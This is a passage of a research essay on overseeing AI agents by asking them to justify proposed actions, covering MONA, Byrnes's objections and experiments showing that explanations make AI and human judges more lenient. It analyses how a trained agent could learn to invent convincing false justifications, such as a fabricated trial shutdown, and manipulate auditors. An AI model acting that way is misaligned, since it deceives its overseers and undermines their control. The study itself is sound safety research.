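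$$p\,G\,\Delta_g > (1-p)\,L\,\Delta_b.$$

If one proposal in ten is good and a bad action does as much harm as a good one does good, asking for reasons does more good than harm only when it raises the approval rate more than nine times as much for good proposals as for bad ones. If approval of good proposals rises from 20% to 65%, approval of bad ones must rise by less than five percentage points. If a bad action does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, the limit falls to half a percentage point.

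A justification can also expose a bad plan, which makes $\Delta_b$ negative. Requiring reasons then works better than approval without them, even if the overseer approves no additional good actions. A justification is most likely to expose a bad plan when the agent must state facts the overseer can look up, and least likely when the overseer has only the agent's word.

### Christiano's dilemma

Some proposals will remain unclear however hard the agent tries to explain them. Christiano gives the example of a particle accelerator in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. The overseer can approve the design blindly or refuse it, and a policy of refusing such designs would mean "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

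The AI in this example has already given its reasons in the inscrutable argument about physics. Asking for reasons makes the dilemma rarer but does not remove it. The overseer faces it only when it cannot follow the reasons, rather than with every action it would not have thought of. An overseer who always refuses such proposals never finds out how they turn out, so the loss from refusing them is permanent. A small trial would provide some experience, but there may be no cheap way to test a particle accelerator.

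Christiano also explains why people would find it hard to keep refusing. Developers who go slowly fall behind those who don't, so they are under pressure to choose the most effective AI over the one that most reliably does what people want. Christiano hopes to avoid this tradeoff by strengthening the overseer. In his proposal, iterated amplification, a human oversees an AI in training with the help of several copies of the same AI, and the group is meant to stay smarter than the single AI it trains. Such a group can follow more arguments than the human could alone. But Christiano expects the human's role to become minimal by the end of training, which leaves mainly the copies to follow the arguments.

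### Byrnes's three losses

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that far more would be lost than a few designs nobody can follow. In the scheme he examines, an agent thinks in isolation and proposes a step, and an auditor scores some of these steps without seeing their results. Shah later confirmed that this is the same idea as MONA. Byrnes accepts that the scheme stops training from rewarding small grabs for power that nobody notices. His main objection is the loss of capability, which may be nothing for today's systems but which he expects to become so large that an advanced agent could achieve little of significance.

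He first argues that training gives the agent a reason to care whether its next step would look good in an audit, but no reason to care whether the project succeeds. Even a lazy employee has some reason to care about the project, because he expects to see his boss again.

Asking for reasons first excludes actions that depend on the history of a project. Byrnes imagines that an agent designing an aeroplane proposes emailing a bolt supplier to ask what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. That may be an excellent question, but an auditor who has not worked on the design cannot tell. Finding the email reasonable is not enough, because the agent has no preference between proposals that look equally good. The audit must be able to identify this one, among a thousand or a million similar proposals, as the only one that advances the project.

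That is a strict standard. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is useful, and the auditor approves 99% of useful proposals and 1% of useless ones. It will approve about ten useless proposals for every useful one it approves. If only one in a million is useful, it will approve about ten thousand useless proposals for every useful one.

A justification can give the auditor some of the history they lack. To justify an email about bolts, the agent could explain that a joint in the wing loads them close to their limit, that tempering affects how brittle they are, and that the supplier's data sheet does not give the tempering temperature. The auditor can check each point without redesigning the aeroplane. Byrnes expects a good enough audit to take almost as much work as redoing the project. Whether he is right depends on how briefly the agent can state what matters. Three facts may be enough to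 justify the email, but a suspicion that the whole wing is wrong may rest on months of work. The agent will also have explanations for useless emails, so the auditor has to look for reasons that would be false if the email were useless.

Shah's replies to other commenters on Farquhar and colleagues' post suggest that the overseer doesn't need to be this discerning. When one asked whether the agent would learn actions that look good but accomplish nothing, Shah gave the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer may approve a click on "Menu", after which the best actions are to go back and then click "Book". The overseer sees the history, so it should not repeat its mistake straight away. Shah expects the agent to waste some clicks but still book the table. He also recommends steps of perhaps a hundred clicks rather than one, which would make each step's purpose easier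 to see but leave more room for hacking within it.

This reply works well for mistakes that are easy to see and do little harm. Shah was discussing agents that are less capable than people and do tasks whose success anyone can recognise. People can see at once that a web page is wrong, but a pointless question to a supplier may still look sensible after the answer arrives. Byrnes's standard may be about right for the aeroplane, though it is too strict for the restaurant.

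The second loss is actions meant to gain information. In Byrnes's example, an agent working on a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, says it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain pulses and proposes to buy the safety standard for $225. The agent may already know the answer and have learned that such requests score well. The auditor can ask whether it would be unsure itself, but its own uncertainty is a poor guide to the agent's, because the agent knows the project better, while the auditor has more time for this one step and a lifetime of other experience.

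An auditor who knows the standard by heart may refuse a purchase the agent needs, and an auditor who has never read it may approve one it doesn't need. This is a problem for Christiano's condition that the overseer should know everything the agent knows and nothing more. Byrnes thinks that without a way to read the agent's internal state, the best possible result is an agent that asks for whatever the auditor thinks would help it.

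The agent can make its request easier to judge by saying what it would do for each possible answer. If it would keep the design at one legal limit and change it at another, the auditor can see that the information matters without knowing how unsure the agent is. If the design would stay the same either way, the standard is not worth $225. An agent that secretly knows the answer could still get the purchase approved, but here that would waste only a little money and time.

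The third loss is actions that cannot be justified in terms a human could follow. Byrnes's example is AlphaGo's Move 37, and he quotes expert Go players who said that if they played like AlphaGo, "our teachers would slap our wrists". He thinks long audits with AI assistance would reduce this loss but not eliminate it. Farquhar and colleagues largely agree, and write that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA. They see this as a tradeoff for an agent that also does not learn harmful strategies nobody understands. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends, in their view, on how much good and how much harm novel strategies could do, and on how likely the agent is to learn each kind. In January 2025 they advised against training the systems of the day with MONA, because the harm those systems could do was limited.

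Byrnes is more confident that the drawback exists than he is about its details. His argument assumes that future AI will learn a model of the world and plan with it, somewhat as a human brain does, and he says the argument may not apply to language models. He also worries that his objections have good answers he has missed. When he and Shah compared their ideas in the MONA discussion, they talked about where the idea came from and how it differs from other work, but they did not settle the dispute about its drawback.

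### Reasons before the act and reasons found afterwards

Farquhar and colleagues note that players saw the brilliance of move 37 after the game, when they knew how it had gone. An overseer would have had to decide whether to approve the move without knowing that, and only reasons available at the time could have helped. The players' later understanding therefore doesn't count against Byrnes, though it may at first seem to.

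Reasons people find afterwards are also less reliable. Once a strange move has won, commentators look for what was good about it. If AlphaGo had lost, they could have explained why the move was a mistake, as they had first thought. An overseer can't base a decision on an explanation that could be adapted to either result.

Before it placed the stone, AlphaGo could have reported its estimated chance of winning and the continuations it had examined. An overseer could have learned from these that the program rated the move highly, but not why the resulting positions were good. Later, stronger programs rate the move as very good, though not the only good one, and they consider it even without a deep search. This suggests that recognising the move's strength takes a judgement of the whole board that is hard to put into words. An overseer could still have approved the move because AlphaGo had played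 so well, but that would have meant trusting its record rather than understanding the move.

One fair way to test whether an agent's reasons would have been enough is to have the agent write justifications for its preferred action and several plausible alternatives before anyone acts. Experts who do not know the outcome then choose among them. If they choose the best action more often with the justifications than without, the reasons helped before the outcome was known. The test also comes close to Byrnes's standard, because the experts have to pick the useful proposal out of several that look alike.

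### Understanding and assent

An overseer can read clear reasons, agree with them and still not understand the plan. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, address this problem for people who decide whether to deploy advanced AI systems. They worry that safety documents, increasingly written by AI and read in a hurry, no longer show that anyone understands them. They propose that decision makers demonstrate five abilities: to reason from the evidence to the conclusion, explain the case in their own words, predict how it would change with the circumstances, challenge it, and say how to revise it if part fails.

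Barrett and colleagues designed tests of these abilities for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. To test explanation, the decision maker explains the safety argument unaided to someone who does not know it, and passes if the listener can restate it. To test prediction, an expert changes one of the conditions, and the decision maker writes down what would follow before seeing the answer. In one version, the decision maker must get right, or reason well about, at least five of six hidden changes. In another test, an expert plants two or three serious errors in a plausible analysis without revealing how many. The decision maker must find and explain them all, but is not penalized for well-argued false alarms.

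The prediction test requires more understanding than a quiz on the agent's text, such as the one Schulman suggested. An examiner might ask the cold-store manager what would happen if the compressors stayed off for nine hours instead of five. At just over a degree an hour, the store would warm from −26 °C to above the −18 °C limit. A manager who had only memorised the plan would not know this. Like the quiz, though, this test would not catch a manager who took a false rate of warming from the agent's text. An examiner can detect this reliance on the text by planting an error that agrees with the rest of it and conflicts only with something outside it, such as last summer's temperature logs.

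No one can understand every part of a complicated plan, so Barrett and colleagues allow what they call warranted deference, in which the decision maker knows what a part contributes and has good grounds to trust someone else's understanding of it. The manager might rely on a refrigeration engineer for the rate of warming. People could responsibly approve Christiano's accelerator if independent physicists had followed the argument. The agent's own assurance is a much weaker ground for trust, since training rewards the agent for winning approval.

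The decision maker also lists what they do not understand and notes whether the decision depends on it. In the trial, one decision maker did not understand at all how the safety case had arrived at its headline probability of 1 in 10,000, and noted that the decision depended on it. In such a case, the decision maker has to learn more, find someone to rely on, or put off the decision. A manager who made such a list for the cold store might discover that the whole plan depended on a single sensor nobody had checked.

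Barrett and colleagues devised these tests but have not yet tried them on anyone, so it is unclear whether people who pass make better decisions. One contributor to the trial warned that a polished argument can make people feel they understand it before they do. Some of the tests are also slow. One gives the decision maker 90 minutes to search for new weaknesses, which is reasonable before deploying a system but not before deciding on each of an agent's requests.

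For routine approvals, a designer could test the overseer instead of checking each decision, by mixing faulty justifications with real ones and counting how many faulty ones the overseer approves. Anthropic's study of permission prompts did something similar with dangerous commands. Comparing this count with one taken without justifications would give an estimate of $\Delta_b$, the extra approval that bad proposals get when they come with reasons. The estimate will probably be too low, because an agent trained to win approval may make errors that are harder to spot than the planted ones.

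## How an explanation changes a judge's verdict

Researchers can measure how much more often a judge approves bad proposals when they come with reasons. They show the judge answers already known to be right or wrong, with and without an explanation, and compare the verdicts. They have run such experiments on AI models and people. Nobody had trained the writers of these explanations to persuade the judge, so the results show what explanations do before an agent has learned to exploit them.

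### Discriminability and criterion

An explanation can help a judge tell right answers from wrong ones, or it can make the judge more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory measures these two effects separately. It assumes that the judge forms an impression of how good each answer is. Right answers look better on average, but the impressions of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The judge accepts every answer that looks better than some threshold.

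Discriminability, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. A judge with a low $c$ accepts readily. Both follow from the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, $R_w$, and the share of right answers it rejects, $R_r$:

$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_r), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_w) + z(R_r)\right].$$

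The function $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose the cold-store manager rejects 84% of bad plans and 16% of good ones, so $d'$ is about 2 and $c$ is 0. Then suppose the agent starts attaching explanations, and the manager rejects 50% of bad plans and 2% of good ones. $d'$ is still about 2, but $c$ falls to about −1. The manager has become more lenient but no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

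Asking for reasons is worthwhile only if it raises $d'$. An explanation that changes only $c$ doesn't help the overseer, who could approve more actions by lowering the approval threshold without reading anything.

The theory also assumes that a judge's threshold, or criterion, can move without changing its discriminability, $d'$. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on language models that had to say whether a text was written by AI. Raising the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at either share. The clearest test is the 14 comparisons in which the model gave a real mix of answers in every condition. The criterion moved reliably in all of them, and $d'$ in only three. The assumption therefore roughly holds, and a model's criterion depends on its prompt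 as well as on the model.

### The JUPE experiment

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, applied these measures to 14 AI models that judge answers about images. Their benchmark, JUPE, contains questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that are not there. A small model, GPT-5.4 mini, answered 180 questions and got 96 wrong. Each judge was given the image, the question and the answer, but no answer key, and rated the answer from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The team counted the two lower ratings as rejection.

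The team kept each answer fixed and varied its explanation. GPT-5.4 mini wrote a chain of thought with each answer and a plain justification afterwards. It also wrote persuasive versions, using 41 techniques such as flattery, threats and appeals to authority. As controls, the team used an empty explanation, which mentioned "key visual elements" without naming any, and a mismatched one from a different question.

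The table gives the average rejection rates of the 14 judges, with $d'$ and $c$ calculated from those averages.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
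| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The rate at which judges rejected wrong answers fell by 12.7 percentage points with a plain justification, 13.8 with a chain of thought and 12.5 with persuasion. Their acceptance of right answers rose by almost as much. Cai and colleagues calculated criterion and discriminability for each judge and then averaged the changes, which gives slightly different figures from the table. The criterion fell by 0.39 to 0.45, a clear shift towards acceptance. Discriminability, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, rose by 0.04 to 0.09 on average, too little to distinguish from no change. It rose for about half the judges and fell for the rest.

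The explanations also overturned confident verdicts. Given a plausible explanation, a judge accepted 36 to 39% of the wrong answers it had previously called "definitely incorrect", and called 23% "definitely correct". With the empty explanation, it accepted 10% and called 7% "definitely correct".

Overall accuracy reflects little of this change. It fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the extra right answers the judges accepted nearly made up for the extra wrong ones. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate overall even though it caught fewer wrong answers.

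### What made the explanations work

An explanation had to support the particular answer for judges to accept it. In the controls, empty explanations made the judges slightly stricter, and mismatched ones made all 14 much stricter. These results rule out the simplest account, that judges reward any text that looks like an explanation.

An explanation did not need persuasive rhetoric to make a judge less likely to reject a wrong answer. Three AI models rated how much rhetoric each of the 41 techniques had added, and the ratings did not correlate with how far rejection fell. Threats, which added the most rhetoric, lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, while packing in as much information as possible, which added the least, lowered it by 14.4. An ordinary account of why the answer is right lowered it as much as either technique, so an overseer who watches for flattery or pressure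 would miss most of the danger.

Highlighting the evidence made judges even worse at catching wrong answers. In a further test on everyday photographs, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with a plain explanation, and 50.3% when the explanation came with a red box around the object named in the answer. The box showed where the object was but gave no reason to think it was the right one.

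Knowing the subject helped the judges only partly. On a separate set of easy questions, they answered 93.2% correctly by themselves and rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers, but they rejected about 77% when the answers came with persuasive explanations.

### Two exceptional judges and some weak remedies

Two judges did not lower their threshold for accepting an answer. One was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 14 at telling right answers from wrong ones without help. Explanations of every kind made it slightly stricter, and empty ones did so by the same amount, so the content of a plausible explanation hardly affected its threshold.

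The other, GPT-5.6 Luna, came closest to what the scheme needs. With plain justifications it rejected more wrong answers (38.5%, up from 28.1%) and fewer right ones (16.7%, down from 22.6%), and its $d'$ rose by 0.50. But it had started barely better than guessing, and empty explanations raised its $d'$ by 0.29, so much of the gain may not have come from the reasons. On the photographs, plausible explanations misled Luna too.

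Cai and colleagues then tested five sentences that could be added to the judge's instructions, using ten judges and persuasive explanations throughout. The two that worked best told the judge to be conservative about accepting answers, or to work out its own answer first. They raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% and 13% relative to explanations alone. The effect varied widely between judges. Telling Gemma 3-12B to be conservative raised its rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points, more than undoing the effect of the explanations, but the same sentence lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point. A designer would therefore have to test such an instruction on the actual overseer. Even when an instruction to be strict works, it mainly moves the judge's threshold for accepting answers back to where it was, and gives the judge no new information about the answer.

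### From answers about images to proposed actions

An overseer that responded to justifications as the average JUPE judge responded to plain ones would approve 10.7 percentage points more of the good proposals and 12.7 points more of the bad ones. If a bad action does as much harm as a good one does good, reading justifications would then help on balance only if more than 54% of proposals were good. If 100 of every 1,000 proposals were good, the overseer would approve about 11 more good proposals and about 114 more bad ones.

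An overseer of actions may do better than JUPE's judges, because a justification can supply facts the overseer lacks, such as the night tariff. In JUPE, everything that mattered was supposed to be visible in the image, so a judge could in principle have decided without the explanation. JUPE is therefore better evidence of the harm explanations can do than of their benefits. The judges also had little chance to investigate, because the team set their reasoning to the lowest level available and gave them no tools, whereas an overseer could look up the tariff or ask for a trial. However, asking the judges to reason before their verdict did not remove the effect.

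The overseer's task is harder in other respects. An answer about an image is already right or wrong, but the value of an action depends on future events. The writer in JUPE was also a small model that had never been rewarded for convincing these judges.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that altering a web agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, can inflate the ratings that AI judges give it.

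In JUPE, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the answer and explanation were separate, and by 0.20 to 0.23 when they were merged into a single response. So an overseer should probably see the proposed action separately from the argument for it.

### When explanations make AI judges stricter

Explanations do not always make AI judges more lenient. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as a low price and good service. Every wrong recommendation broke exactly one requirement, and the models were always shown a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work. In the most elaborate version, it claimed to have re-examined the requirement that a wrong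 recommendation broke.

The judges rejected 99.3% of wrong recommendations without any account of the checking and 100% with the most elaborate one. But they also rejected more of the correct recommendations, 60% instead of 39%, when the reviews did not name the restaurant. Discriminability, their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, stayed high at about 2.3 to 2.7, but they became more inclined to reject overall. Three judges accounted for most of the change, and two Claude Opus models barely changed.

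About 60% of the wrongful rejections cited uncertainty about which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews removed this objection and sharply reduced wrongful rejections, but the three susceptible judges still became stricter as the claims became more detailed. These judges seem to have tried to confirm each claim of a completed check and counted any they could not confirm as a fault. Mismatched explanations in JUPE may have made judges stricter for a similar reason, because nothing in them fitted the image.

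A bad approval usually does more harm than a refusal, which can justify some extra strictness in an overseer. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, a detailed account of the checking is worth including only if a missed error does about fifteen times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. The difference may be that large when a warehouse full of food is at stake. But the errors in their experiment were already easy to catch, so the accounts could add almost nothing. The experiment does not show what happens when an error is hidden from the judge.

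Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, found that seeing the reasoning behind answers can lead a weak judge to accept more of them and a strong judge to accept fewer. The models judged short factual answers by a small model, Qwen3-8B, which had got only 23.2% right. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, it accepted 57.8% without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8% when it saw the reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 63.4% to 76.2%.

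The gain in accuracy came from the judges becoming stricter, although this result looks like the best case for showing a judge the reasons. With the reasoning in view, Claude wrongly accepted 8% of the wrong answers, down from 29%, but it also rejected 44% of the right ones, up from 9%. Neither judge became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as far as 500 questions can show. With the reasoning, $d'$ went from about 1.9 to 1.6 for Claude and from 1.5 to 1.4 for DeepSeek. Stricter judging was bound to raise accuracy on this test because three in four answers were wrong.

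On school mathematics, seeing the reasoning instead raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%. Accuracy rose because 94% of the answers were right and the judge now accepted 99% of them all, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones.

The strong judges' strictness also depended on which model wrote the reasoning. When the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 produced the answers and the reasoning, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers. This case is more relevant to unfamiliar actions, since the agent proposing them may be at least as capable as its overseer. Tu and colleagues also inserted statements into the reasoning. True but irrelevant facts made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer, and false statements had a stronger effect. The judges were therefore responding to the content, but they also penalized disjointed reasoning, which has little to do with whether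 the conclusion is true.

### Empty reasons at the copying machine

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known experiment on how people respond to reasons. At a university library in New York, an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") and others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

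| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| Empty | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| Real | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues concluded that when little is at stake, people respond to the form of a request and hardly notice the reason's content. When compliance takes more effort, they think about the reason, and an empty one no longer makes them more likely to comply.

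Popular accounts often keep only the first half of this claim and present "because" as a magic word. Even the full claim has weak evidence. According to a blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the 33-point gain from giving an empty reason when asking for a small favour has a standard error of 14 points. The difference between small and large favours, on which the theory rests, has a standard error of 19 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

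A partial replication by the psychologist Valerie Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the result, though Folkes's wording differed from the original. People at copying machines agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick, so they must have noticed what the reason was. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the popular one.

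The evidence that an empty reason is enough to persuade people is poor, and in JUPE empty reasons did not persuade the AI judges. It is still plausible that they could work for approvals, because an overseer clicking through routine requests is in much the same position as someone granting small favours.

### People checking AI answers

Better evidence about people comes from experiments in which they check what an AI has told them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to decide whether claims written to fool readers were true. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, which were right 78% of the time, and a third saw ten Wikipedia passages instead. A fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. A fifth saw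 both the passages and the single explanation.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, one-sided explanations raised accuracy from 59% to 74%. People who read the passages did about as well, at 73%, but took 2.5 minutes per claim instead of one. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help, and they spent no longer on those claims than on the others. Many of them wrote that the explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted it.

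Two-sided explanations removed this harm but also most of the benefit. People could no longer simply adopt ChatGPT's verdict, so they had to choose a side themselves, usually the one they thought made the stronger case. This could mislead them because ChatGPT invented facts when it had to defend a falsehood. To support a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it wrote that he ranked third in career wins, when he ranks fifth. Sometimes ChatGPT failed to argue for the wrong side, so both explanations reached the same conclusion, and readers took this agreement as a sign that the conclusion was true.

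Which format works best depends on how often the AI is right. Based on the figures in the table, one-sided explanations beat two-sided ones if the AI is right more than about 60% of the time, and beat the passages if it is right more than about 70% of the time. These thresholds are rough because the claims that ChatGPT got wrong may also have been harder for people, and each group had only 16 people. An overseer needs to know how reliable the agent is before it can tell whether reading the agent's reasons will help, and it has little evidence of that reliability when the actions are unfamiliar.

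*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with more recent models. Each of the 308 participants got eight yes-or-no questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were right. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, and some with both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI, with $d'$ and $c$ calculated as before.

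| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often than with its right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's mistakes often matched what people already believed. Explanations mainly made people readier to agree. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as an overseer would want, and hardly changed people's overall readiness to agree.

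Explanations also led people to ask fewer follow-up questions. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, people followed up on 65.3% of answers. When it gave one, they followed up on only 27.6% and felt more confident in their own answers. An overseer who reads a satisfying justification may therefore stop asking questions even when the agent is mistaken.

Counting how often people agree with an AI overstates its influence, because some of them would have given the same answer anyway. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts only the cases in which a person's first decision differed from the AI's, and compares how often people switched when the advice was right and when it was wrong. Overseers could be tested the same way if they scored the action before reading the justification.

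### What set the helpful explanations apart

Explanations raised accuracy most in Si and colleagues' experiment, where the readers knew little and the AI was usually right. In those conditions, people gain by trusting the explanation even if they cannot judge it. The same trust misled them whenever the AI was wrong, so the benefit came more from the AI's reliability than from the reasons it gave.

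Some explanations contradicted themselves, which helped people catch the error. When people saw only a one-sided explanation and rightly went against it, their most common reason was that it contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). Kim and colleagues found contradictions in three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers, and people relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with no explanation. One explanation stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. The error would have been harder to spot in a bare "yes". An overseer can ask for figures that have to fit together, such as the rate of warming and the length of the shutdown in the cold store. This protection is fragile because an agent could learn to make its errors consistent.

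Sources helped because they could contradict the AI's answer. Forty-five participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment wrote that they had rejected the AI's answer when its sources conflicted with it. Sources helped even though people opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one. The links came from a search tool, and the researchers found the sources real, relevant and mostly accurate. An agent that picks its own sources could leave out those that contradict its claims. The red box in JUPE also pointed to evidence, but it marked whatever object the answer named, so it could never contradict the answer. The electricity company's published tariff could contradict the agent's claim about night prices, provided the manager gets it from the company.

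## What agents learn when convincing explanations are rewarded

The main objection to asking for justifications is that an agent will learn to write convincing ones whether or not they are true. An agent in training gains by convincing the overseer, because its reward is the overseer's score and the overseer reads the justification before scoring. The AI models that wrote the explanations in JUPE and similar experiments had no such incentive.

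### The argument from persuasion

The argument is that when an agent's score depends on its justification, the agent will learn to invent justifications more and more often. Some false justifications score as well as true ones, training reinforces whatever scores well, and inventing a convincing case is often easier than finding a good action.

Many training algorithms let the agent attempt a task several times and reinforce the attempts that score above average. Suppose the cold-store agent drafts eight cooling plans. Six are honest and score 0.5 each. In the other two, the agent adds that a trial shutdown went well last week, though no trial took place, and these score 0.8 each. The average is 0.575, so training makes the agent invent trials more often and write honest plans less often. This happens even if the agent never intended to deceive, as long as a few early drafts contain a false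 claim the manager can't check.

Each part of the argument can fail. If whoever scores the action never reads the justification, the score doesn't depend on it, but the justification also can't help them judge the action. A false justification scores as well as a true one only when the overseer can't tell them apart. Judges in JUPE often couldn't, but a manager who looks up the tariff will catch a false one. Training also reinforces only what the agent tries, so it won't reinforce a lie that the agent never drafts.

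The least certain claim is that inventing evidence is easier than finding a good action. When true and false explanations score equally, training mostly strengthens whichever kind the agent already produces more often. An agent can invent a trial in one sentence, but it needs some understanding of the store to come up with a plan that really cuts the bill. Still, an agent that is already good at a task may find good actions more often than it finds lies that work.

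### The incentive that MONA leaves in place

MONA narrows the problem without removing it. The result about control incentives in Farquhar and colleagues' paper, Theorem 3.1, relies on a test applied to the causal diagram. The agent has an incentive to control a quantity exactly when a path of arrows leads from its decision through that quantity to something that training rewards. MONA cuts the paths to later rewards but keeps the one that ends in the overseer's approval, $r_i^A$.

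A justification adds another path to the diagram. The agent now chooses an action $a_i$ and an explanation $e_i$ together, and both affect the overseer's belief $b_i$ about how the action will turn out:

$$(a_i, e_i) \to b_i \to r_i^A.$$

By the same test, the agent has a control incentive on the overseer's belief. The diagram does not distinguish a belief based on evidence from one based on an invented trial. Farquhar and colleagues accept this consequence of their theorem, and write that the agent has an incentive to make a human rater think the action will lead to desirable outcomes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* supports this with a separate proof that deception is one of two ways training on human feedback can fail when the raters see only part of what happened.

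MONA does exclude persuasion spread over several steps. An ordinary agent could gain by making modest, accurate forecasts throughout July so that the manager believes a bold, false one in August. MONA does not reward the agent's July forecasts for an approval they help win in August.

Unfortunately, this also removes a common reason for honesty. An employee who invents a trial result has to worry that the manager will find out. Byrnes compares an agent trained this way to someone who believes, with every email, that the world will end just before they press "Send" and that their boss will then judge the email at the Pearly Gates. That person has no reputation to protect. If the electricity bill later shows that a forecast was false, the overseer can't go back and lower the score, because approval would then depend on the action's consequences. The overseer can only be more suspicious of similar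 claims next time.

### Byrnes's prediction and Karnofsky's reply

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes predicts how an agent's explanations will change when it is rewarded for convincing its auditors. At first, the agent learns to explain clearly why it proposes a step, as the designer wanted. The explanations then become more elaborate and gradually turn into subtle manipulation, and eventually into outright disinformation where the auditors can't check for themselves. Byrnes presents this as an expectation, not an experimental result. It is worrying partly because the early stages would look like success. An overseer who saw the explanations get fuller and clearer every week would have no obvious moment at which to stop training.

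Byrnes still accepts that the scheme stops training from rewarding small grabs for power. He was examining the version by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and reports Karnofsky's reply that proposing steps that look better than they are is not the kind of habit that leads to an AI catastrophe. Byrnes is inclined to agree, and adds that manipulating auditors into giving a high score is much less bad than manipulating them into helping the AI escape.

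The reply is reasonable, but it only addresses catastrophes. An agent with no long-term plan can still invent a trial that persuades a manager to approve a change that thaws the stock. A misleading justification can do more harm when the overseer approves more at once, so a designer can limit the harm by keeping steps small, although this doesn't make the justification less convincing. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable damage in one go. Such a step may be long for a weak agent, but it may have to be very short for a strongly superhuman one, and they don't know how short.

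Byrnes also has a worry that Karnofsky's reply doesn't address. Auditors think about the future, so an agent has to think about it too in order to predict their judgments. Its expectations about the future then correlate with reward, so training may leave it with desires about what happens later as well as about its next score. In ordinary circumstances both kinds of desire lead to the same behaviour, and training strengthens both. They may lead to different behaviour only in a new situation, where a capable agent could act on its long-term desires before anyone corrects it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. If it happened to an agent trained on its justifications, the agent would already be practised at persuading its overseers, a milder failure that would make this one worse. Byrnes thinks the remedy is to work on an AI's motivations directly, which this kind of supervision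 doesn't make any easier.

### Persuasion training with Old Bailey trials

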